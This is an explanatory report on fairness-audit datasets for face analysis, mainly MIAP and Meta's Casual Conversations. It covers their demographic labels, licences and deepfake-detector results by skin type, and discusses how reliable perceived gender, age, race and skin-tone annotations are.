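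This leaves feminine and masculine people in the middle and older age groups as the four groups with both labels known. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, give sizes for these groups ranging from 254 to 21,195. They describe these as numbers of images but count only 13,762 MIAP images in total, so the group sizes are probably numbers of people. Either way, the smallest group is very small for a dataset of this size. In MIAP's test set as a whole, only 1,376 boxes are labeled "older".

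MIAP's photographs come from Flickr. Xiang and colleagues cite estimates that 42.8% were taken in North America, 36.2% in Europe and 1.7% in Africa. Google identified the images in November 2015, so all of them are at least that old. Unlike Adience, MIAP was not filtered with a face detector, but every image had to have a person label that a classifier had first proposed. MIAP therefore includes people the classifiers missed only if they appear alongside someone the classifiers recognised.

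Women and men in MIAP also tend to appear with different objects. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, trained a small neural network to predict MIAP's gender label from only a list of the objects detected in the image. It was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The objects could include clothing such as skirts, which annotators may have used to choose the label. A different network, given the image with the person blacked out, was right 58.3% of the time. A detector's gender gap on MIAP could therefore come partly from people's surroundings or clothing.

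### What do its makers allow?

Researchers can use MIAP to train person detectors and to compare a model's errors between groups. Schumann and colleagues suggest training one detector on the original boxes and another on the new ones, to see whether the missing boxes affect what a model learns.

MIAP's creators warn against gender and age classifiers because they believe the risks of such software outside fairness research outweigh any benefits. As a further precaution, they hid the gender labels of young people. But the annotations' Creative Commons licence allows anyone to adapt them and rules out further restrictions, so the warning appears to be a request and not a condition of the licence.

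## What does Casual Conversations contain, and who labelled it?

Because Facebook paid the adults in Casual Conversations to appear on camera, it could ask them for their age and gender. It released the first version in April 2021 and, after renaming itself Meta, a second in March 2023 with more countries and more labels. Participants in both versions can have their videos removed.

### What the first version contains

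Facebook originally recorded the videos in Atlanta, Houston, Miami, New Orleans and Richmond for the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a competition to build software that recognises deepfakes (videos in which a computer has altered or replaced someone's face). The 3,011 participants gave unscripted answers to questions from an approved list, and each appears in about 15 one-minute videos. Some videos show two people but have labels for only one of them, so an auditor has to work out which face the labels describe.

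Each participant has one label each for age, gender and skin type, and these labels apply to all of that person's videos. Participants gave their own age and gender, and eight annotators voted on skin type. Annotators also marked which of the 45,186 videos were recorded in dim light.

Hazirbas and colleagues made a smaller set of 6,022 videos to balance dark and bright recordings. It has two videos per person, one dark and one bright wherever both existed, and 37.3% of the videos are dark. The set includes everyone in the full dataset, so the mix of ages, genders and skin types is the same.

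The three age groups (18–30, 31–45 and 46–85) are of similar size. Skin types are balanced only in pairs, with Types I–II, III–IV and V–VI each making up about a third of participants. An auditor who compares the six types separately will find some groups much smaller than others.

### How many people chose "Other" or gave no answer?

Facebook's descriptions of the gender question differ. Facebook AI's announcement, *Shedding light on fairness in AI with a new data set* (2021), lists the choices as male, female and other. Hazirbas and colleagues list a fourth category, "N/A", which covers both people who preferred not to say and answers that the team removed during data cleaning, so an auditor cannot tell the two apart.

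Only 0.1% of participants chose "Other", which is about three people. Three age estimators scored 66.67%, 83.33% and 100% on this group, equal to four, five and six out of six, as expected from three people with two videos each. This is too few people for an audit to estimate an error rate for those outside the two main categories.

The number of missing answers is less clear. Facebook AI lists 3,011 gender labels and 3,011 age labels on the dataset's page, which suggests that it counts "N/A" as a label. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, a later paper by Meta researchers (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022), gives the group sizes below. The last two columns are calculated from them.

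| Attribute | People in each group | Sum | Short of 3,011 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1,627 female, 1,294 male | 2,921 | 90 |
| Age | 931 aged 18–30, 1,046 aged 30–45, 870 aged 45–70, 62 aged 70 and over | 2,909 | 102 |
| Skin type | 1,646 Types I–III, 1,329 Types IV–VI | 2,975 | 36 |

Annotators gave everyone a skin type, so the 36 people missing from the last row are probably missing for another reason, such as a failure to extract a usable picture of the face. The same 36 may also be missing from the gender row, so between 54 and 90 participants were neither "male" nor "female" in the data. Excluding the three who chose "Other", about 50 to 90 people have no gender label, or 2% to 3% of the dataset. By the same reasoning, between 66 and 102 people have no age label.

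### Why the makers used self-report for gender and skin type instead of ethnicity

Hazirbas and colleagues argue that people may look very different from how they identify, so labels from observers or models build the observer's assumptions into the dataset. They describe the participants' own labels as "relatively unbiased". This argument is stronger for gender identity, on which the participant is the best authority, than for age, which a participant could misstate. Facebook AI reports that human validators in the US verified all the labels, but does not explain how they verified the ages and genders that participants gave.

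Hazirbas and colleagues had several reasons for not labelling ethnicity. Observers may have unconscious biases about ethnic groups, and a person's apparent ethnicity may not be their actual one. An African American and an African may also look alike but belong to different categories. The researchers considered skin tone a more relevant way to group people because image-analysis software responds to visible features.

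The FairFace paper had objected that skin tone captures only one dimension of appearance and that lighting changes how it looks in a picture. Hazirbas and colleagues replied that their annotators saw frames from several videos of each person, recorded in different light. This answers the objection about lighting but not the first one, because two people with the same skin tone can have very different faces.

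Most objections to ethnicity labels apply to labels assigned by observers. Facebook could have asked participants for their ethnicity, as it did for their gender, but it asked for neither their ethnicity nor their place of origin. An auditor therefore cannot check whether a performance gap between skin types also appears among people who identify with the same ethnic group.

### How well did deepfake detectors work across skin types?

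Hazirbas and colleagues first used the new labels to test the five winning detectors from the Deepfake Detection Challenge. Facebook had built almost half of the challenge's hidden test set from Casual Conversations videos, some of them turned into deepfakes. The researchers matched 4,945 of these test videos to the participants' labels and compared the detectors' results by age, gender, skin type and lighting.

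One of their measures was log-loss. A detector gives a probability that a video is fake, and its log-loss on that video is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 2.30 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes count heavily. The table shows the average log-loss for each group, and lower is better.

| Detector | All videos | Type I | Type II | Type III | Type IV | Type V | Type VI |
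|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.195 | 0.147 | 0.180 | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.208 | 0.265 |
| WM | 0.176 | 0.110 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.146 | 0.183 | 0.202 |
| NTechLab | 0.166 | 0.142 | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.099 | 0.176 | 0.209 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.179 | 0.204 | 0.144 | 0.177 | 0.209 |
| The Medics | 0.213 | 0.164 | 0.218 | 0.226 | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.219 |

Four of the five detectors did worst on Type VI, the darkest skin type. The fifth, The Medics, did slightly worse on Type III than on Type VI. Seferbekov's detector, which won the challenge, had the same loss on Type VI as if it had always given the correct answer a probability of 77%. The equivalent probability for Type I was 86%.

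Facebook AI said all five detectors struggled with fake videos of people with skin Types V and VI. The log-loss figures, which combine real and fake videos, support this better for Type VI than for Type V, where two detectors did better than their own average. The losses also don't rise steadily as skin gets darker, since every detector did better on Type IV than on Type III. Type IV is one of the smaller groups, with roughly 300 of the 3,011 participants if the published group sizes are right, so a few unusual people or videos could have shifted its score, and Hazirbas and colleagues give no margins of error.

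They also examined real videos that the detectors wrongly called fake. All five detectors made this mistake on the same 38 videos, and by the published percentages, 19 of those showed people with Types V or VI. The paper does not report how many real videos of each group were in the test, so a reader cannot calculate each group's error rate. If a third of the real videos showed people with Types V or VI, in line with the whole dataset, those videos were twice as likely as the others to be called fake by all five detectors.

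The same caution applies to gender. Women make up about 54% of the participants and appeared in 54% to 60% of each detector's errors on real videos, so they were overrepresented by at most about six percentage points.

Hazirbas and colleagues suggest possible causes for the differences but did not test them. The rest of the challenge's data may have had fewer darker-skinned people. The competitors' training methods, such as how they sampled or altered images, may have widened the differences. Competitors also had no demographic labels, so they could not easily have noticed a gap during development.

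Face detection, which is also the first step here, is another possible cause of the gap. Hazirbas and colleagues ask at the start of their paper how often it causes the errors, but the test scored only the final verdict and so could not measure this. Rerunning the deepfake detectors with the correct face positions supplied would have separated face-detection errors from errors in the later step. Deepfake software may also make more convincing fakes of some people than of others, in which case part of the gap would come from the test videos.

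Dim lighting is a less likely explanation. Four of the five detectors had a slightly lower loss on dark videos than on bright ones, and NTechLab's loss rose only from 0.164 to 0.171.

Hazirbas and colleagues also tested age and gender classifiers on the smaller set of videos and found much lower precision in gender classification for Types V and VI.

### What the second version added

The first version covered one country and had few labels. *Casual Conversations v2* (Hazirbas, Bang and colleagues, 2022), a design paper for its successor, reviews how governments and researchers categorise people and proposes a longer list of labels. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes what Meta then collected.

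| | Version 1 (2021) | Version 2 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,011 | 5,567 |
| Videos | 45,186 | 26,467 |
| Countries | United States | Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Philippines, United States, Vietnam |
| Labels from participants | Age, gender | Age, gender, language or dialect, location, disability, physical adornments, physical attributes |
| Labels from annotators | Skin type, lighting | Skin tone, voice pitch, activity, recording set-up |

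The second version has more people but fewer videos per person, almost five on average. Participants answered a question in their own words or read aloud from a translation of Dostoyevsky's *The Idiot*, so auditors can compare speech recognition on the same text in different languages.

The design paper proposed seven gender options: cis man, cis woman, transgender man, transgender woman, non-binary, a free-text answer and "prefer not to say". ("Cis" means that someone's gender identity matches the sex assigned to them at birth.) Most participants identified as cis men or cis women, so the other options did not produce large groups for comparison.

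The adornment labels record features such as make-up, glasses, beards and head coverings. An auditor who finds that a face detector misses more men than women could use these labels to check whether beards explain the difference. The first version does not have them.

Annotators labelled skin tone on both the Fitzpatrick scale and the Monk Skin Tone scale, a ten-step colour scale made to describe skin tone in images. In the design paper, Hazirbas and colleagues recommended using both so that auditors could compare results with earlier work on the Fitzpatrick scale and also have a scale that covers light and dark tones more evenly. Annotators recorded how confident they were in each label. They judged voice pitch from the audio alone, so that the speaker's appearance would not influence them.

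The second version of Casual Conversations dropped the first version's lighting label. The design paper proposed marking videos as dark or light, but the released files record only related details, such as the weather and whether the person was indoors. An auditor who wants to test software in dim light needs the first version.

Participants' age and gender also differ by country. The median participant was 25 in India and 34 in the United States, and India had a higher ratio of cis men to cis women than the other countries. A difference in error rates between Indian and American participants could therefore partly reflect age or gender.

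### Which labels did Meta leave out?

Meta left out race, ethnicity and facial expression in every country. In the design paper, Hazirbas and colleagues argue that race combines several things that can conflict, including how people see themselves, how others see them and their ancestry. Like Buolamwini and Gebru, they note that racial categories vary between countries. They considered location, skin tone and language enough for a basic analysis without collecting such sensitive data. They excluded facial expression because people express emotions differently across cultures, and because such labels could reveal things participants did not intend to share.

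Porgali and colleagues do not describe withholding any other label in particular countries. They report that every question was optional, so some answers may be missing more often in one country than in another. Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023) lists 5,567 labels for each question, the full number of participants, so readers cannot tell from these totals how many people declined to answer. Meta released each participant's country and state or region, but not the city, which the design paper had proposed collecting.

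### What does the licence allow?

Users of the first version may use its labels to test models but not to train them. Hazirbas and colleagues attribute this limit to the dataset's small size and its coverage of a single country. The dataset's page permits training on the videos without the labels, although the announcement describes the dataset as "purely for model measurement".

It is also unclear whether users may train models on the speech transcriptions, which Facebook added later in 2021. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021), the paper that introduced them, presents them as suitable for training new models as well as testing existing ones. But the dataset's page lists the transcriptions among the labels and states that users cannot train any model with the labels provided.

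The second version has looser terms. Porgali and colleagues generally allow training on the dataset, but not with its labels for age, gender, disability, physical adornments and physical attributes. Skin tone is not on that list, so a developer could apparently use the second version to train a skin-tone classifier, which the first version's terms forbid.

The licence for the first version of Casual Conversations has kept it out of at least one audit. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* tested how well face detectors cope with image corruption, such as artificially added blur or noise, using 75 corrupted copies of every picture. According to the paper, the licence limits modifications and might therefore forbid such copies, so the researchers left the dataset out to avoid possible legal liability.

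This was a cautious reading of the licence, not a ruling by Facebook or a court. Samuel Dooley, the study's joint first author, had included Casual Conversations in an earlier audit, which used the same method to test commercial detectors. Without the dataset, the 2022 study could not compare error rates by skin type.

### Can researchers still get both versions?

Meta's pages still listed both versions as "open access" in mid-2026, the first in July and the second in June. The phrase appears under "access cost", so it means only that the data is free of charge. The pages still describe each version's licence as "limited", and the restrictions on training are unchanged.

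Researchers were also still using both versions in 2026. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, published that April, used them to test four models that process images, audio and video. Anyone planning an audit in late 2026 should confirm that the downloads still work and keep a copy of the licence they accept.

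## What does a gender, age or race label taken from a photograph measure?

A photograph shows how someone looked at one moment, so an observer who labels the person's gender, age or race from it can record only an impression. Such labels suit audits about impressions, but an auditor who treats them as facts about the person will misread the results.

### Gender identity, presentation and perception

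Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender. Presentation is how they look and dress, and perception is the category an observer puts them in. For most people all three match, so users of a dataset can easily overlook which one it records.

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) describes a photograph of a man in drag that IBM's image-analysis service classified as female and Microsoft's as male. IBM's answer matched his presentation and Microsoft's matched his identity, so which service counts as wrong depends on which of the two the label records.

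The researchers examined ten commercial services. Eight classified gender, all with two categories, usually "male" and "female". One of these, Clarifai, called the attribute "gender appearance" and used "masculine" and "feminine", which is close to MIAP's wording and to what a photograph can show.

They also collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven gender hashtags that people had added to their own posts. Three of the hashtags were non-binary, genderqueer and agender. A service with only two gender categories cannot label any of those 1,050 photographs correctly. The services also did consistently worse on transgender people than on others.

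### The case against labelling gender from faces

Keyes (2018), in *The Misgendering Machines*, reviewed 58 papers on gender classification from leading pattern-recognition journals and conferences. About 95% treated gender as binary, 72% as unchangeable, and 60% as a matter of bodily features. In one paper, the researchers wrote that they suspected a face tagged as female was "a man in a wig", and did not consider that the person might be trans.

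Keyes's main objection concerns who decides a person's gender, not how accurate the software is. Trans people's gender differs from the one others assigned them at birth, which Keyes takes as evidence that a person's gender is settled by their own knowledge of it. Software that infers gender from a face lets someone else decide, even if its training data includes trans people. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive version of such software "a contradiction in terms". Keyes advises researchers to ask people for their gender, and designers to consider whether they need to know it.

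Keyes cites a study of Twitter users as evidence that the software often contradicts people. Of 2,433 users whose profiles contained words such as "wife" or "mother", the software classified 82% as female, and of 2,033 users with words such as "husband" or "dad", it classified 86% as male. The classification did not match the profile for about one user in six. This figure is rough because a profile picture can show someone else, and a search for single words might count a man who mentions his wife as a woman.

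In *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018), Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 trans people. Several said that gender is internal and that software could not read it from a body, however many categories it used. Others said that make-up, hormones and surgery change how a person looks, that not everyone can get them, and that nobody can change their bone structure at will. Most thought that being misgendered by a machine would be worse than being misgendered by a person. Some of them reasoned that a person can be corrected, or that people see computers as objective. Three expected to mind it less, including one who said the mistake would only show that the machine was stupid.

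The researchers recruited thirteen people, largely through Facebook groups and personal contacts, so the study cannot show how common these views are. But the argument that appearance doesn't determine gender does not depend on how many people hold it.

Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020), in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, applied the same criticism to datasets. They studied the documentation of 92 image databases used for face analysis and repeatedly found the categories "male" and "female". Most of the databases had no stated source for their gender or race categories and no description of how annotators had applied them. The same is largely true of Adience and UTKFace.

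### When is a perceived label the right one?

The usual reply is that people are often treated according to how others see them. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, report the argument that researchers cannot ignore racial categories, because the race that others believe someone to be affects that person's life. The same is true of gender, since an employer who discriminates by gender after glancing at a photograph is reacting to perceived gender. An auditor testing whether photo-ranking software does the same would want perceived labels, because self-reported labels would put some people in the wrong groups.

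This reply works well when the label only sorts people into groups, but less well for gender classification, where the software is also scored against the label. If an observer and the software both label a trans woman as male, the auditor counts a success, although the software has misgendered her. If the label were her own description, the auditor would count the same output as an error. Keyes's proposal to audit gender classifiers on pictures of trans people would therefore need self-reported labels.

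Each of the four datasets can answer a different question about gender.

| Question | Label needed | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Does a gender classifier contradict people's own descriptions? | Self-reported gender | Casual Conversations |
| Does a person detector miss people more often if they look feminine? | Perceived presentation | MIAP |
| Does a gender classifier agree with human observers? | An observer's judgement | Adience |
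| Does a gender classifier agree with an earlier model whose output a person checked? | A machine estimate | UTKFace |

The reply also does not answer part of Keyes's objection. Even if an auditor uses a gender label only for grouping, someone still assigned that gender to a stranger without asking.

### How far is apparent age from real age?

Age is different because a person's date of birth determines it, whatever the person or an observer believes. *ChaLearn Looking at People 2015* (Escalera, Fabian and colleagues, 2016) describes a collection of 4,691 photographs with both real and apparent ages. People uploaded photographs through two websites and gave the real age or a good approximation. Other users guessed the age, and the average guess is the apparent age.

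The collection has 144,893 guesses, or about 31 per photograph, so a single careless guess has little effect on the average, but averaging does not remove mistakes that most observers share. If nearly everyone overestimates the age of bald men, the average guess for them will be too high. On one of the two websites, players earned more points the closer they came to the average guess, which rewarded agreement with other players rather than accuracy about age.

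Escalera and colleagues used the photographs for a competition in estimating apparent age. They scored each estimate as follows:

error = 1 − exp[−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)]

Here x is the software's estimate, μ is the average guess and σ is the standard deviation of the guesses, which measures how much observers disagreed. An estimate equal to the average scores 0, and one far from it scores nearly 1. If the average guess is 40 and σ is 5 years, an estimate of 45 scores 0.39. The same estimate scores 0.86 if observers agreed more closely and σ is 2.5 years.

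This is reasonable for a competition but could mislead a fairness audit. If observers disagree more about the ages of one group, the software can be off by more years for that group and still get the same score. The difference in error between groups would then look smaller than it is in years.

The collection could be used to measure how far observers' guesses are from people's real ages, and whether the errors are larger for some groups. Escalera and colleagues report neither. They plot the overall distributions of real and apparent age, but these can look alike even when individual guesses are far off. For example, if observers take a 30-year-old for 40 and a 40-year-old for 30, the two distributions are identical. We therefore have no good estimate of how far Adience's age groups are from people's real ages, or of how much the error differs between men and women.

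### Which kind of age does an audit need?

NIST scores age estimators against people's ages on record, whereas most of UTKFace's ages began as estimates by the model DEX. The difference matters most near a legal age limit. A 17-year-old who looks 20 should fail an age check for buying alcohol, but an auditor using apparent age would count a pass as correct. UTKFace's labels are probably off by several years on average, so they are also too imprecise to separate 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds.

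In *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, Singal (2026) reported in September that the ranking of age-estimation algorithms in NIST's recent tests changes with the weight given to each age, the demographic group, the image resolution and the age limit. A shop that sells alcohol should therefore look at the results for people near the legal age, since an algorithm with a low average error across all ages may do badly on teenagers.

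For face detection, the choice between apparent and real age is less obvious. A detector responds to how a face looks, so apparent age may explain its misses better than real age does. But discrimination law protects a 60-year-old on the basis of their real age, so an audit meant to support an age discrimination complaint needs real or self-reported age.

### How do UTKFace and FairFace divide people by race?

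UTKFace has five race categories and FairFace has seven. The table matches them as closely as possible.

| UTKFace | FairFace |
|---|---|
| White | White |
| Black | Black |
| Asian | East Asian, Southeast Asian |
| Indian | Indian |
| Others (such as Hispanic, Latino and Middle Eastern) | Latino, Middle Eastern |

*FairFace* starts from US Census Bureau categories. It splits some groups on the grounds that they look clearly different, and drops Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because it found very few pictures of them. It also treats Latino as a race that annotators can judge from a face, although it acknowledges that many people consider it an ethnicity. It gives the example of an Asian immigrant in Latin America, who can be ethnically Latino. An annotator who saw only that person's face would probably choose an Asian category.

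Researchers disagree about who belongs in each of UTKFace's race categories. AICIP lists Middle Eastern people under "Others", but the FairFace paper's comparison of datasets groups them with White people. The same comparison describes UTKFace as racially balanced, although the dataset has about six White faces for every face labelled "Others".

The FairFace paper also gives a rough measure of how well its race labels match UTKFace's. The researchers trained a race classifier on each dataset and tested it on the other, after merging categories. The classifier trained on FairFace agreed with UTKFace's labels for 93.6% of White people and 80.1% of everyone else. The classifier trained on UTKFace agreed with FairFace's labels for 80.0% and 69.3%, respectively. Some of the mismatches are classifier mistakes, so the mismatch rates overstate how often the labels conflict.

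### Do datasets apply the same racial categories consistently?

Khan and Fu studied this question with four face datasets (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, but not UTKFace), using the categories Black, White, Asian and South Asian. They trained one classifier on each dataset, expecting it to learn the rules that the dataset's annotators had followed. They then used each classifier to label the faces in the other datasets.

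| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on its own dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Every classifier did worse on average on the other datasets than on its own, although two scored higher on at least one of the others. This could mean that annotators followed different rules, or only that the other datasets contained kinds of faces missing from the classifier's training data. To separate these explanations, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. Except for LAOFIW, classifiers trained on the same dataset generally agreed with each other more than classifiers trained on different datasets did, even though each had only a third of the training data.

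Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules. The evidence supports this but doesn't prove it, because classifiers trained on pictures from the same source may also pick up the same irrelevant cues, such as lighting or photographic style.

They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means the classifiers agree completely, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce. If they agree 85% of the time and chance would produce 25%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.8. The researchers also collected sets of 27 to 49 faces from eight ethnic groups, with two groups per racial category. The table shows how much the classifiers agreed on each category and on its two groups.

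| Category | Kappa | Group with more agreement | Group with less agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.78 | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Asian | 0.73 | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asian | 0.65 | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| White | 0.62 | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |

Differences within each category are larger than those between categories. Khan and Fu suggest that the datasets agree on people who fit a stereotype and disagree about the rest. High agreement is therefore not always a good sign. The classifiers may agree about Black faces because the datasets contain few people who look like the Ethiopians in the test.

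In BFW and RFW, which have several photographs of each person, the classifiers also disagreed repeatedly about some people while agreeing almost every time about others. Adding more photographs of the same people would not resolve these disagreements.

Human observers have similar trouble. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) asked 19 people to identify the race of faces. They correctly identified White, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. UTKFace puts Latino and Middle Eastern faces under "Others" but gives Indian faces their own category, so its "Indian" labels may be less reliable than its "White" or "Black" ones.

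### What does one "Indian" label hide?

About 4,000 UTKFace pictures carry the label "Indian", which does not specify what part of India or South Asia the person comes from. In *IndicFairFace*, Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a dataset to show the variety that such a label covers. Its basic version has 7,200 pictures, with 100 of men and 100 of women for each of India's 28 states and 8 union territories. Where they had too few pictures, they added altered copies, such as flipped or rotated ones. A larger version with 14,400 pictures adds copies with altered colours, so it does not contain twice as many people.

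They used the dataset to test models that match pictures to text. An even split across India's 36 states and territories would put about 14 faces from each in the models' top 500 matches for "Indian person", but a few states dominated, including Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu and Gujarat.

This test shows what the models associate with the word "Indian", and UTKFace's annotator may have had different associations. But Khan and Fu describe how the same thing could happen in a face dataset. Some people in north-east India have features that are more common in East Asia. An annotator who judges by appearance might label them "Asian", and software errors on their faces would then count toward the error rate for Asian people rather than Indian people.

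IndicFairFace's labels also have limits. Mohsin and colleagues labelled each picture from Wikimedia Commons with the person's state of birth, so someone born in Mumbai to parents from Tamil Nadu counts as a face from Maharashtra. For states with too few such pictures, they searched Google for phrases such as "Mizoram man face" and checked the results by hand. The search results may favour faces that look typical of a state.

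### How often do observers get perceived gender wrong?

A perceived label records an observer's impression, not the person's identity, so it is wrong only if most other observers would have chosen differently. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this happens in FACET, a 2023 dataset whose gender labels come from human observers.

Researchers trained a gender classifier to label people in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures. The classifier agreed with the human labels for 95% of people in the Phase dataset, but for only 90% in FACET. The researchers then ran several other models on FACET, which disagreed with its labels for 10% to 13% of people. When they looked at some of the disputed pictures, some of the labels seemed wrong. They concluded that about 10% of FACET's gender labels are probably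 errors.

This is an inference rather than a count, because Girrbach and colleagues do not say how many pictures they inspected or how many labels they judged wrong. The models must also have made mistakes. If they were wrong about 5% of people, and their mistakes were unrelated to the annotators', the same disagreement would imply that 6% to 9% of the labels are wrong. On the other hand, comparing labels with models cannot reveal cases where both are wrong.

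Perceived race is much less certain. Girrbach and colleagues had two people label 648 pictures by race or ethnicity, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.65. The classifier's average agreement with them was nearly the same, 0.64. A better classifier could hardly score higher on such labels, because the two people did not always agree with each other.

### What happens when a model is judged by a similar model's labels?

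Labels that begin as a model's guesses can hide the mistakes that an audit is meant to find. Suppose a model labels photographs of 100 women with short hair and mislabels 20 of them as men. A human checker corrects five of these labels but misses the other 15. An auditor then uses the labels to test two new classifiers.

| Classifier | Women it really misclassifies | Errors the auditor counts |
|---|---|---|
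| Makes the same 20 mistakes as the first model | 20 | 5 |
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 15 |

The worse classifier appears to make only a third as many errors as the perfect one, because it repeats the mistakes that remain in the labels. The auditor would also greatly underestimate how often it misclassifies women with short hair. UTKFace has this risk because its labels began as a model's estimates.

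FairFace has a milder form of this problem. Three online workers labelled each face, and the makers accepted any answer that at least two of them gave. If all three gave different answers, three more workers labelled the face, and the makers discarded it if those three also disagreed. The makers then trained a model on the resulting labels and rechecked by hand only the faces for which the model's prediction differed from the label. They therefore did not recheck faces on which the workers and the model had made the same mistake. Discarding disputed faces also makes the remaining ones easier to classify than faces in general.

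Girrbach and colleagues relied on models more heavily. Three models labelled 3 million pictures of people by gender, and the researchers kept 100,000, nearly all of which all three models had labelled the same way. They trained their classifier on 80% of these and tested it on another 10%, where it scored 97.2%. That score measures how well the classifier reproduces the three models' labels on pictures where they nearly always agreed. The comparisons with human labels are better evidence of its accuracy.

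Schumann and colleagues avoided model-generated gender and age labels in MIAP because the classifiers producing them might be biased. Auditors who have to use a dataset with such labels can check the labels by asking several people to label a random sample without seeing the existing ones. The sample has to include pictures on which the audited models and the labels agree, because both may be wrong in the same way.

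## How reliable are skin-type labels?

Annotators assigned the skin-type labels in Casual Conversations by judging video frames. Annotators who rate skin this way usually come within one type of each other but often disagree about the exact type. Their labels can therefore separate very light from very dark skin, but are much less dependable for people near the boundary between two groups.

### What the Fitzpatrick scale was made for

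The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick introduced his scale in 1975 to help doctors choose doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disorders. It originally had four types, all meant for white skin, and he added Types V and VI for darker skin in 1988. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) trace this history in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* and describe how doctors use the scale. A dermatologist asks how the patient's skin reacts to the sun, and may also inspect it in person. Patients can also choose their own type from written descriptions. Type III skin, for example, sometimes burns and slowly tans to light brown, while Type IV skin burns little and always tans to moderate brown.

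A photograph doesn't show how skin burns or tans, so an annotator can judge only how dark it looks. Howard and colleagues therefore argue that types read from photographs are not Fitzpatrick types. Sunburn is irrelevant to an audit of face software, so a rating of visible colour may suit the audit better than a true Fitzpatrick type. But because the scale defines its steps by sunburn, annotators have no fixed colours to compare a face with.

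Critics also complain that the scale divides light skin more finely than dark. Hazirbas and colleagues acknowledge that three of the six types cover white skin, two cover brown and only one covers black. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, cite a study in which only 42% of an ethnically diverse group fitted the standard definitions. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites evidence that people with darker skin in particular find the scale less inclusive than the alternatives.

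The Monk Skin Tone scale, used in the second version of Casual Conversations, is one such alternative. Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, limited it to ten colour swatches to avoid giving annotators too many choices. Annotators match a face to a swatch instead of guessing how the person's skin would react to the sun. However, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* that no public document explains how Monk chose or spaced the ten shades.

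### How eight votes became one label

Eight raters labelled Casual Conversations and marked the cases they were unsure about. Hazirbas and colleagues counted each unsure vote as half a vote and recorded the skin type with the highest total. The hypothetical vote below shows what this procedure can hide.

| Type | Sure | Unsure | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| IV | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
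| V | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The recorded label would be Type III, although more raters chose Type IV and five of the eight thought the person's skin was darker than Type III. An auditor who saw only the label could not tell this person apart from someone all eight raters confidently called Type III.

Giving unsure votes less weight makes sense if unsure raters are wrong more often, but the weight of one half is arbitrary. With a weight of three quarters, Type IV would win by 3.25 to 3. Hazirbas and colleagues do not explain how they broke ties, and their description of the procedure includes no agreement rate. An auditor who had all eight votes for each person could repeat the audit without the people whose votes were split and see whether the gap changed.

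### How often do raters agree?

Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021), in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, had three people assign Fitzpatrick types to about 1,950 mugshots of African American men from MORPH. All three chose the same type for 34% of the pictures. Exactly two agreed on 61%, and all three differed on 5%.

The researchers then tried two ways to improve these results. Showing the raters an example face for each type did not make them more consistent, and correcting the colours so that every picture had the same grey background helped only slightly. After both changes, each pair of raters was within one type of each other for at least 89% of the pictures. However, the sample's limited range of skin tones made this level of agreement easier to reach. If most of the men had Types IV to VI, a rater who answered "V" every time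 would be within one type for most of them.

Schumann and colleagues tested the Monk scale with 1,515 photographs of 19 people, whose correct tones Monk had chosen. Five paid annotators from each of five countries (India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana) rated each photograph. The median of all 25 ratings was within one step of Monk's choice for 18 of the 19 people.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly:

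ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance from rater disagreement)

An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement. Within each country, the ICC was between 0.86 and 0.94 across all the photographs, and between 0.82 and 0.95 on a set of poorly lit ones. But raters can have a high ICC and still often choose different tones. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), which applied the Monk scale to uncontrolled photographs, annotators had an ICC of 0.939 but chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time. They were within one step of each other 88% of the time.

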